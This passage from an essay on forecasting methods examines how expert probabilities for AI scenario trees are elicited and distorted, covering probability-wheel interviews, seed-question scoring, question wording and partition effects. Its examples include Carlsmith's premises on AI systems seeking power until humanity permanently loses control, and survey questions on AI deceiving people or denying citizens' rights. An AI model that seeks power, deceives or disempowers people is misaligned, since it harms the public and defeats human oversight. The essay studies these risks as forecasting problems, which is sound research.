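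Structuring means defining the quantity so tightly that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking for clarification. "Largely automated" fails this test. A rule that passes might date the milestone to the first day when AI agents at any one company have completed more than half of the research tasks that the company finished in the previous 90 days. A research task would be one that takes a skilled researcher at least a day, and the agents would get credit for it only if no person spent more than 15 minutes on it. Whoever has to settle the question in 2031 cannot see inside the company as a clairvoyant can, so a survey would also need to require that a named evaluator publish the finding. Experts would then be forecasting disclosure as well as automation, which should lower their probabilities.

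The conditioning phase addresses biases before they affect the expert's probabilities. People give too much weight to vivid events because they come to mind easily. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overweights a recent, high-profile system failure. If the expert has just watched an impressive demonstration, the interviewer asks what they would have said the day before, and how reliable such demonstrations have been. A published forecast can act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. To reduce its influence, the interviewer asks the expert to imagine that it is 2031 and the milestone never came, and to explain why. Staël von Holstein and Matheson also warn that a coherent story raises a probability even when some of its steps are unlikely, which is a problem for scenario trees because every branch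 comes with a story. They suggest countering this bias with an equally coherent story that has the opposite ending.

Only then does the interviewer bring out the probability wheel, a disk with an orange and a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The expert chooses between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and the other pays if the wheel stops with the pointer on orange. Since the fork assumes rapid progress, both bets are void if progress turns out slower. The interviewer starts with easy choices:

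| Orange sector | The expert prefers |
|---|---|
| 20% | the milestone |
| 90% | the wheel |
| 50% | the milestone |
| 70% | the wheel |
| 60% | neither |

The interviewer obtains a probability of 60% without asking the expert to name a number. The interviewer then repeats the procedure for other dates in no particular order, and plots the answers out of sight so that the expert doesn't try to fit a smooth curve.

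Verifying means showing the expert what the answers imply. Suppose the expert gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 35% by 2028, 38% by 2029 and 60% by 2030. The chance of arrival is then 25% during 2028, 3% during 2029 and 22% during 2030. The expert may have a reason for the dip, such as an expected pause in development in 2029, or may want to change an answer. Finally, the interviewer offers new pairs of bets. If the curve is right, the expert should find the two bets in each pair equally attractive.

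A sample interview in the manual illustrates how much one person's answers can change within a sitting. When asked directly, an employee gave a 10% chance that a product would sell more than 3,000 units. Using the wheel, he later gave about 5% for more than 2,500 units, which implies at most about 5% for more than 3,000. A third technique, in which he bet on ranges of sales, produced a narrower spread than the wheel. The interviewer trusted the wheel, and the employee agreed. Another interviewer might have resolved the conflict differently, so the final number depends partly on the interviewer.

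Staël von Holstein and Matheson argue that people who assign distributions without an analyst often do it badly, even if they know statistics well. If they are right, their argument counts against nearly all the AI forecasts in use, because those come from online forms. Their evidence is long consulting practice and psychological research on bias, mostly about quantities like sales and costs. It gives good reason to expect that experts would misread fewer questions in an interview, but it doesn't show how much more stable the probability they give to a branch like automated research would be.

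### Scoring experts with seed questions

An interviewer can refine an expert's answers without learning how accurate the expert is. When 33 people guessed the number of beans in a jar and gave ranges they were 90% sure of, only 12 of the ranges contained the true number. Roger Cooke's classical model measures this kind of overconfidence and bases each expert's weight on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the model, along with the SHELF and IDEA protocols, among the methods rigorous enough for gathering expert opinion for a risk model.

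Each expert answers the questions of interest and also a set of seed questions. An answer consists of three values, which the true figure has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. They mark off four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true figures, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 out of 20. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the actual ones, the gap between them is

I = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

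and the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by bad luck. The analyst looks up 2 × N × I, where N is the number of seed questions, in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For 20 questions, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low:

| True figures outside the expert's 90% ranges | Calibration score |
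|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. This information score compares the probability in each bin with the share of the plausible range that the bin covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores 0, because those answers only place the value somewhere on the scale, while an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

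An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The weights are rescaled to sum to 1 and used in a linear pool. Narrow ranges raise the information score but can't make up for poor calibration. An expert with four misses and an information score of 1 has a raw weight of 0.62, and one with six misses and a score of 2 has 0.21. If only these two are pooled, they get about 75% and 25% of the weight. A third expert with ten misses and a score of 3 would have a raw weight of 0.0004.

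To apply the model to AI milestones, analysts have to ask about arrival dates, because a date is a quantity and they can read branch probabilities off the expert's curve. The main difficulty is finding seed questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) points out that a forecast can in principle be scored once the outcome is known, but nobody can score a forecast for 2040 before then. Seed questions about AI therefore have to cover the near term, and skill at answering them may not carry over to distant milestones. The experts must also not know the answers already, which is hard to arrange when results are public within hours and lab employees see them even earlier.

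Correlation between seed questions is another problem, because the chi-squared calculation treats them as independent. If AI progress in one year exceeds expectations, a cautious expert may miss ten benchmark questions in the same direction for that one reason, and the score would count ten separate mistakes.

Using only a few seed questions doesn't solve the problem. The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used four, which is hardly enough to distinguish a poor forecaster from a good one. On four questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss half the true answers gets a calibration score of 0.25, while one whose ranges miss none gets 0.84 if the answers fall evenly around the expert's medians. On 20 questions, the score for missing half was 0.0001.

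Some narrower fields do better. *Scalable Delphi*, which tests language models as panel members, focuses on AI-assisted cyberattacks because three published benchmarks provide observable answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, is less optimistic about using human experts, because formal elicitation is slow and costly and few people know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

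### Letting the experts choose the forks

Encoding and seed questions both require an existing tree. In the conditional trees study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues instead asked the experts to propose the forks. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, and then looked for earlier events that would change that probability.

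For each event, the interviewee brainstormed possibilities, picked one, filled in the details and gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened. The interviewers usually tried to trace a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. They began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these didn't suit people who expected fast progress, so the interviewers let interviewees set their own. There was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

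Trees with different events and dates can't be averaged, so a team of question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact resolution rules, and adjusted thresholds where an outcome looked too certain. One idea became a "warning shot" question about AI systems preventing people from exercising ordinary rights. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. The 5% threshold is part of the branch's definition, and the question writers were responsible for the final wording.

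Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers kept about a dozen questions for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question. This survey checked whether people's probabilities were coherent and prompted them to revise any that weren't. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance overall, an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance after that event. The last two answers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, which contradicts the first.

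To choose between questions, the researchers calculated the value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their belief. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Their version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For an event c and an ultimate outcome U, the usual calculation is

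value = P(c) × D(U given c) + P(not c) × D(U given not c)

where each D is the divergence between the updated belief and the original one:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

with p the probability of U before the news and q the probability after it. The early sign of rapid progress in the example tree had a 30% chance of appearing, and would move the probability from 25% to 50% if it did and to 14% if it did not. The two divergences are 0.144 and 0.035, so the value is 0.3 × 0.144 + 0.7 × 0.035 = 0.067. A question that settled the matter completely would score 0.562, so this one resolves about 12% of the uncertainty.

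The real questions were much less informative. The best one, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and meeting an ineffectual response, averaged 6.3% among the superforecasters, and the one about a warning shot averaged 3.6%. The researchers compared these with ten of the AI questions with the most participants on two forecasting platforms, the best of which reached 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025; chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in forty). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

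The ratio of nine is based on the opinions of eight people. All of them put the risk of extinction below 1%, and all had just spent a long time debating it with worried experts in another of the Institute's projects. One person can strongly affect an average over so few people, and McCaslin and colleagues report that the warning shot question scored high partly because of a single strong opinion. For every question, at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The popular questions were also easy to beat, since people follow them for their own sake and not as clues to extinction.

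The one-minute filter also seems to have been weak. The researchers let through one near-term question picked at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts then ranked it second among the 2030 questions. The questions they threw out may well include good forks.

A smaller survey of 11 concerned experts suggests how much a tree depends on the panel. The figures are the factors by which each event would multiply the risk of extinction:

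| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep people from ordinary rights, by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| AI deceives people in a visible incident, by 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High investment in AI with poor safety indicators, by 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Some of the gap arises because the superforecasters started from an average of 0.25% and the experts from 17%, which would exceed 100% if multiplied by 13.4. The different starting points don't explain the pathogen result, which raised one group's estimate of the risk and lowered the other's. But only four to six experts answered each question, so I would not base a plan on that difference. Even the direction of an update can depend on the details. In the Institute's other project, a similar group of worried experts said that escalating warning shots with many deaths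 would lower their estimate, mainly because society would react.

Nobody knows yet whether forecasters will update as they predict, and the 2030 questions will be the first real test. The researchers also tried to fill in a whole tree by asking the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four questions. Ten questions would require 1,024 scenarios.

### When experts dispute the diagram

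The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to build a larger model, in software, that would estimate the likelihood of various failures. It would have a node for each important hypothesis about AI risk and a link wherever one hypothesis bears on another. Because AI experts disagree about the diagram itself, the team concluded that they could not use the method they could have used in a settled field: showing experts the diagram, correcting it, asking for a probability at each node, averaging the answers and running a simulation.

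Terminology was also a problem. A date for "high-level machine intelligence" means little if respondents understand the term differently or reject it. The team also gave the example of asking whether "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that pursue goals of their own, will emerge. Researchers who worry about mesa-optimizers disagree about what they are, and those who aren't worried often can't answer the question. Most answers to a survey on that node would therefore come from researchers who are worried.

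David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert groups cards bearing terms from AI safety however seems useful, adds missing terms and explains the choices aloud, while an interviewer asks whether others would agree. This is a structuring phase that encodes no probabilities. When the team described this work, they had tried it only among themselves, and long discussion was the only good way they had found to summarise the piles. They were also unsure whom to count as an expert, and the people they most wanted to interview had the least time.

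The team wanted to keep such disputes visible rather than average them away, and considered adding nodes for doubts about the model as a whole, such as the unreliability of long-range forecasts. This approach is honest about the disagreement, but it delays assigning weights, perhaps indefinitely. A planner who needs numbers this year has to use a diagram that some experts still dispute.

### Six premises and a thousandfold spread

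Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, drew his own. Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, split the route to catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), presents this as a complete argument with a probability on every step. In short form, the premises are that by 2070:

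1. it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position;
2. there are strong incentives to build and use them;
3. it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use;
4. some of them seek power in ways that do great damage;
5. this grows until humanity has permanently lost power;
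6. the loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's own figures multiply to about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and the answers of twelve reviewers are public. Nine of the twelve gave a figure for every premise. The table shows percentages and also has a row for superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment consulted in 2023.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall, as stated |
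|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
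| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

Without Thorstad, the other eight reviewers' products still differ by a factor of about 100, although on most premises the highest answer is no more than about five times the lowest. Taking logarithms, as for errors along a path, splits the variance between reviewers into six parts, one for each premise. Each part is the covariance of the premise's log with the log of the product. Premises 3 and 5, the difficulty of alignment and the permanent loss of power, each account for about 25% of the variance. Feasibility accounts for 20%, damaging failures for 17% and the final premise for 11%. Incentives account for only 2%, because the reviewers who gave that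 premise low probabilities did not have especially low products.

With Thorstad included again, premises 3 and 5 account for 84% of the disagreement. He was sceptical of permanent disempowerment and wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power. The top two steps keep their ranking, but their share depends heavily on him. With or without him, more work on the date in premise 1 would settle only a modest part of the disagreement. The answers on premise 1 are also several years old and would probably be higher today.

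For these nine reviewers, averaging paths gives a higher probability than averaging branches. The mean of their nine products is 11%, while the product of their mean branch probabilities is 5.6%. The median product is 3.5%. Something similar probably happened with the superforecasters, whose group figures for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, although their group figure for the whole chain was 1%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used geometric means of odds to get a headline figure of 1.6%, whereas the ordinary mean of the same estimates is 9.7%.

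Unclear definitions also weakened the estimates. Lifland, Thorstad and a second anonymous reviewer all questioned what kind of AI system premise 1 describes, so the premise had not passed the clairvoyant's test. The second anonymous reviewer also gave premise 6 a tiny probability, possibly after misreading it, a mistake an interviewer would have caught quickly. The superforecasters put premise 1 at 80% but gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The two events differ, but many readers would treat them as the same fork. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the premises for its own purposes, replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future", which is too vague for anyone to assign a probability.

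Kokotajlo and Soares raised a deeper objection, the "multiple-stage fallacy". If you split any event into enough steps and give each a modest-sounding probability, the product will be small. People may fail to imagine how different the world would be once the earlier steps had happened, and the chain may leave out other routes to the same end. Kokotajlo's stated probability of 65% is well above the 44% he got by multiplying his probabilities for the steps. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, and he merged several of the steps to arrive at more than 77%.

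Splitting can still be useful. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend it for rare events, because people can't tell one tiny probability from another and the wheel works well only between about 10% and 90%. In the bean experiment, three more people estimated the jar's dimensions and the packing density separately and let a computer combine them, and all three of their ranges contained the true number. But three people is a small sample, and there is a known formula for a jar's volume but none for AI catastrophe. It is therefore sensible to also ask the expert for the probability of the whole path directly, and to have them reconcile the two answers.

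Carlsmith called the views in his draft "rough, unstable", and about a year later he had raised his estimate of the risk from 5% to more than 10%, according to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his argument. The superforecasters' estimate of 1% changed his view only somewhat, because he had not found their written arguments very persuasive and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did.

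## Experiments on question wording and on how a tree is divided

Carlsmith's reviewers all assessed the same six premises, so nobody can tell how much their probabilities would have changed if he had worded the premises differently or used eight instead. Randomised experiments can measure such effects, and several experiments on wording have included AI researchers. The best evidence on how dividing a tree into branches affects probabilities comes from studies that asked people why a car might not start.

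### A year or a probability

The largest wording experiment was part of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Adamczewski reanalysed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey's results from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. A random half of those who forecast a milestone saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The other half saw three dates (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and gave a probability for each.

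The two halves produced different curves, so the format affected the answers. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The people who supplied years put a 50% chance of it at 17 years away, and the people who supplied probabilities put it at 34.

Those two figures depend on fitted curves, but the median raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, show the same gap:

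| Shown a probability | Median year supplied | Shown a year | Median probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years away | 10 years away | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years away | 20 years away | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years away | 40 years away | 50% |

A scenario tree with a branch for "every task within 20 years" would therefore give it a weight of 50% or 30%, depending on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. The effect is just as clear for a more ordinary milestone, the automation of retail sales. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those who supplied years thought it would reach a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

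The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found the same thing, as did a separate 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The paper analysed forecasts from 296 researchers and used a different definition of human-level AI. Respondents who supplied years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who supplied probabilities, the equivalent of 17 years instead of 40. In a statistical model that also included respondents' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

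Nobody has shown why this happens. The printed numbers may act as anchors, so that respondents who see 40 or 50 years on the form take such dates more seriously than those given a blank space. If so, small mistakes in a questionnaire could affect the forecasts. The 2016 survey mistakenly set the longest horizon for high-level machine intelligence at 40 years, instead of the 50 used for other milestones, and the team kept the mistake so that results would be comparable.

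Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is reasonable, but it means the published 2047 date for this milestone is a compromise between two groups who disagreed by a factor of two. A survey that used only one format would have produced a different date, with no evidence that the format had affected it.

### Every task or every occupation

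Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation in two ways. The question about every task received 1,714 usable answers. The other, with 774, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than sixty years in both earlier surveys.

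The researchers put full automation of occupations 69 years later than full automation of tasks, though logically it should come at the same time or somewhat earlier. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation could be left. But machines could take over every occupation before they can do every task, because people also do things that nobody pays them for. Among those who supplied probabilities, the median chance of automation within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

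Counted from 2023, the wait is three and a half to four times as long under the occupations question, for both the 10% and the 50% dates. The wait for a 10% chance rises from 4 years (2027) to 14 (2037), and the wait for a 50% chance rises from 24 years to 93. The 10% dates are closer together only because both waits are shorter.

Respondents may have understood the questions to be about different things. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" and list some possible explanations. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives a longer list. Several of these explanations can be checked against the survey's numbers.

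Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The average probability of automation within 20 years was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. If the instruction explained this whole gap, and a disruption would rule out automation, the researchers must have put the chance of avoiding disruption at 12.3/34.7, or 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of disruption. The same calculation for ten years gives 67%, so all of the risk would have to fall in the first decade. It is hard to believe that many AI researchers thought this.

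The survey's answers count against another possible explanation, that "occupation" may bring to mind physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, while "task" brings to mind work on a screen. When people were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare practitioners, management, and the arts and media. If robotics had been the main worry, manual trades should have been near the top.

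Some respondents may have forecast when firms would replace their workers, although both questions specified feasibility rather than adoption. This can't be ruled out from the survey, but an SRI interviewer could have checked by asking.

The examples seem to me the most likely explanation, and they would make most of the gap a framing effect. Before the occupations question, respondents forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be automated last. The date for all occupations depends on the last one, so people who had just pictured that job would naturally answer late. People who got the tasks question weren't prompted to look for the hardest task. A survey could test this explanation by putting the same list of examples before both questions.

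Another result suggests that respondents forecast a general idea of human-level AI and pay less attention to the exact definition. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about an easier milestone, machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and the 50% date was 2060. The 2016 answers about a harder milestone, which covered every task, gave 2058 with the same pooling method. The two groups answered three years apart, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the easier milestone should have had a clearly earlier date.

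The 2023 survey contains a third, indirect estimate. Respondents said what fraction of the way to human level their own area of AI had moved since they began working in it. Extrapolating that pace gives a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years estimated for tasks and far from the 93 for occupations. But human-level performance in one area is a lesser achievement than full automation, so the similar figures don't show that the 24-year estimate is correct.

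Adamczewski merges the two questions because he sees them as framings of one question. He notes that the original team already merged the two answer formats, so refusing to merge these would be inconsistent. He also concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, because part of what looks like disagreement between experts is sensitivity to wording. Merging is fair for a headline, but a planner with a branch called "full automation by 2050" should run the model once with each question's weight, since an average of 2047 and 2116 is not an answer to either question.

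### Rewordings with smaller effects

Other changes of wording did much less. Three random groups in the 2023 survey each got a different question about extinction:

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

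Grace and colleagues call these answers mostly consistent, which is fair compared with the 69-year gap, but the estimates in the first two rows are in the wrong order. Losing control of advanced AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the second event can't be more probable than the first. Given the spread of the answers, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same reversal (15.7% and 20.5%). Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy, and it fits the SRI manual's warning about coherent stories. In a scenario tree, experts could give a branch whose label names a vivid cause a higher probability than a broader branch that contains it.

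Adding research on bias to a list of examples of AI safety research had no visible effect on how much priority respondents thought safety research should get (p = 0.56).

At the other extreme, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave far lower answers, and different ways of asking produced estimates nearly a millionfold apart. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers might vary less, but nobody has tried this experiment on them. Wording errors can also occur when results are reported. After criticism in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its description of one LEAP result from a probability to a share of panellists.

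### Splitting and pruning branches

All these experiments changed the wording but kept the number of options the same. The classic work on the number of options is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches, and theirs covered the reasons a car fails to start. Different people saw versions with four to eight branches and judged how much each branch contributed to starting failures.

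When Fischhoff and colleagues pruned a tree of car problems by leaving out some of the main causes, people should have moved the missing probability to the catch-all branch for other problems. They moved too little of it, because they were largely insensitive to what was missing. This was true of both college students and experienced garage mechanics. People also judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

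Pruning an AI tree could work the same way. Suppose an expert assigns 40% to slow progress, 35% to moderate and 25% to rapid, but the form offers only "slow", "rapid" and "anything else". "Anything else" should get 35%. If the expert gives it 15% and divides the other 20 points between slow and rapid in proportion to their original probabilities, rapid progress rises from 25% to 33% without any new information.

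The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen later explained partition dependence as a pull towards equal shares. People start by dividing the probability evenly among the options in front of them, then adjust for what they know, and stop too soon. A simple version is

stated probability = (1 − k) × belief + k × (branches the event covers / all branches)

where k is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the expert ignores their own knowledge).

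Neither Grace and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the number of branches at random, so partition dependence among AI experts is mostly inferred from other fields. But the 2023 survey allows a rough check. All respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and they gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9%. Respondents gave extinction or disempowerment an average of 16.2% on a question where the only alternative was that it doesn't happen. If anything, the five-way figure should be the higher one, because extinction is only one of the extremely bad outcomes and the five-way question assumed that advanced AI would arrive.

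A pull towards equal shares would explain this, since an equal share is 20% with five options and 50% with two. The equations

(1 − k) × belief + 0.20k = 0.09

(1 − k) × belief + 0.50k = 0.162

give k = 0.24 and a belief of about 5.5%. This is only a hint. The two questions also differ in wording, and both had a median of 5%, whereas a pull on everybody would have moved the median too. Perhaps a minority answered a yes-or-no question with something near fifty-fifty because they had no idea.

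With k at a quarter, the stated weight of rapid progress would depend on the tree as follows:

| Expert's belief | Rapid is one of three branches | Rapid is one of five | Rapid is split into three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 27% | 24% | 34% |
| 60% | 53% | 50% | 60% |

Increasing the number of branches from three to five lowers the stated probability of rapid progress by about three points, whatever the expert believes. That hardly matters for an expert who believes the probability is 60%, but for one who believes it is 5%, it removes a quarter of the stated probability. Splitting the rapid branch itself has a larger effect, and researchers are likely to split it because that is the future they want to see in detail.

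A proper test would randomly assign AI experts to different trees. If answers vary as much as they did on extinction, with a standard deviation of 23 points, the test would need about 750 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point effect. Comparing one branch of three with three branches of five would need about 190 per version. The 147 experts in the economic-effects survey would not be enough for either comparison, but a survey the size of Grace and colleagues' would be large enough for both.

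### Ten steps to 0.4%

A tree can also be divided lengthwise, by splitting one path into more steps. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), in which Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got a 0.4% chance that AI would take over nearly all human work, at human wages or less, within twenty years. They gave 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to training them fast enough and 16% to running them for under $25 an hour. Most of the later steps involved avoiding setbacks such as wars and regulation.

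Critics thought it was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which Soares and Kokotajlo had described in their reviews of Carlsmith. A tendency to shift estimates towards equal shares could be one cause. Someone who believes the chance of a yes is 95% at each of ten yes-or-no forks should put the chance of a yes at all ten at 60%. If k is a quarter, they would say 84% at each fork and end up with 17%.

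But this only partly explains the 0.4%. The three steps above multiply to 3.8%, and the other seven reduce that by only a further factor of ten. A pull towards 50% would also have raised the 16% estimate. The low total comes largely from a few pessimistic estimates, which readers can dispute individually.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the steps are correlated, which was a common complaint about the method. The estimates in *Transformative AGI by 2043* already account for this correlation, according to a reply to a comment on the paper. The reply explains that the 46% probability of building enough chips and power plants is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and that it would be much lower without that condition.

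A longer comment on the essay raised a harder problem, which is that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in others. If five independent quantities are each as likely to fall above their average as below it, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. If very efficient software can make up for mediocre chips in the same way, then requiring AI to clear every hurdle separately is too strict.

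The authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities. I don't think that answers the objection, because the five quantities are independent, so their conditional probabilities are still 50% each and still multiply to 3%. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the probability of the wrong event. The critic did withdraw part of the objection, because the essay's cost step allows for software far more efficient than the brain and so includes some of these trade-offs.

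It remained unclear what each number referred to. When asked about the 60%, one author said it meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. But training time and computing costs are separate steps later in the chain, so a forecaster could easily count the same obstacle twice. The author also agreed that slow training would be an obstacle if the algorithms arrived in 2038, but not if they existed today. The 40% is therefore an average over possible arrival dates, which the chain does not show.

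The setbacks raise a similar question about order. The authors gave them a combined 62% chance of derailing progress. But if the earlier steps have all happened by 2043, no war or regulation can have stopped them, so the chance of derailment at that point should be close to zero. The authors replied that the setbacks come before success. In that case, the earlier probabilities have to describe a world without setbacks. The steps can go in any order as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The order makes only a modest difference here, because dropping the setbacks altogether would raise the total only from 0.4% to about 1%.

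So a long chain doesn't force a low answer, and real obstacles belong in it. It does make two mistakes easy: timid answers at each step, and routes that bypass a step. Forecasters can look for both by estimating the whole path directly and comparing. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which applies this idea to AI systems, works out how large a gap to tolerate. It assumes that a forecast of p has a random error of typical size σ√(p(1 − p)). For three steps a, b and c and a direct forecast d, the typical gap between abc and d is then

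σ × √[b²c²a(1 − a) + a²c²b(1 − b) + a²b²c(1 − c) + d(1 − d)]

If σ = 0.05, a 50% forecast varies by 2.5 points. Three steps at 80% multiply to 51%, and the typical gap between that product and a direct answer is 3.3 points. Noise could therefore explain a direct answer of 48%, but one of 65% would need another explanation.

The same formula extends to longer chains. For Kokotajlo's six answers on Carlsmith's premises, it gives a typical gap of about 3 points. His gap was 21 points, far too large to be explained by noise of that size, but these are only one person's answers. To measure how much the splitting itself lowers a forecast, a survey would have to randomly assign some AI experts to forecast the whole path and others to forecast the steps.

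### Language models as test subjects

Experiments of this kind are much cheaper to run on AI systems. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described risky decisions to language models in terms of either gains or losses, with identical probabilities. The models' advice changed category in 32% of the groups of matched questions. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. The framing also shifted the models' response to risk about five times as much when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%.

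Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models changed their advice about 7% of the time when they got the same wording twice. The surveys of AI researchers have no such baseline, since each respondent saw only one version, once. Putting the probabilities into one standard form before asking for advice cut the changes from 34% to just under 7%, the same as when the wording was repeated.

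The models in that study received the probabilities and gave advice, whereas a forecaster has to estimate them. But a similar design would suit scenario trees. A developer could give one model the three-branch and five-branch trees 750 times each in an afternoon. This would measure the model's k, which might differ from that of human experts.

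## Delphi rounds and other group revision

In the wording experiments, people answered alone and the researchers kept their first answers. In a Delphi study, participants revise their answers over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s. In an early trial, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The largest estimate was 100 times the smallest in the first round and about twice the smallest by the fifth. Nobody has found out whether the experts converged on the right number, and much the same is true of panels that forecast distant AI milestones.

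### One fork, three rounds

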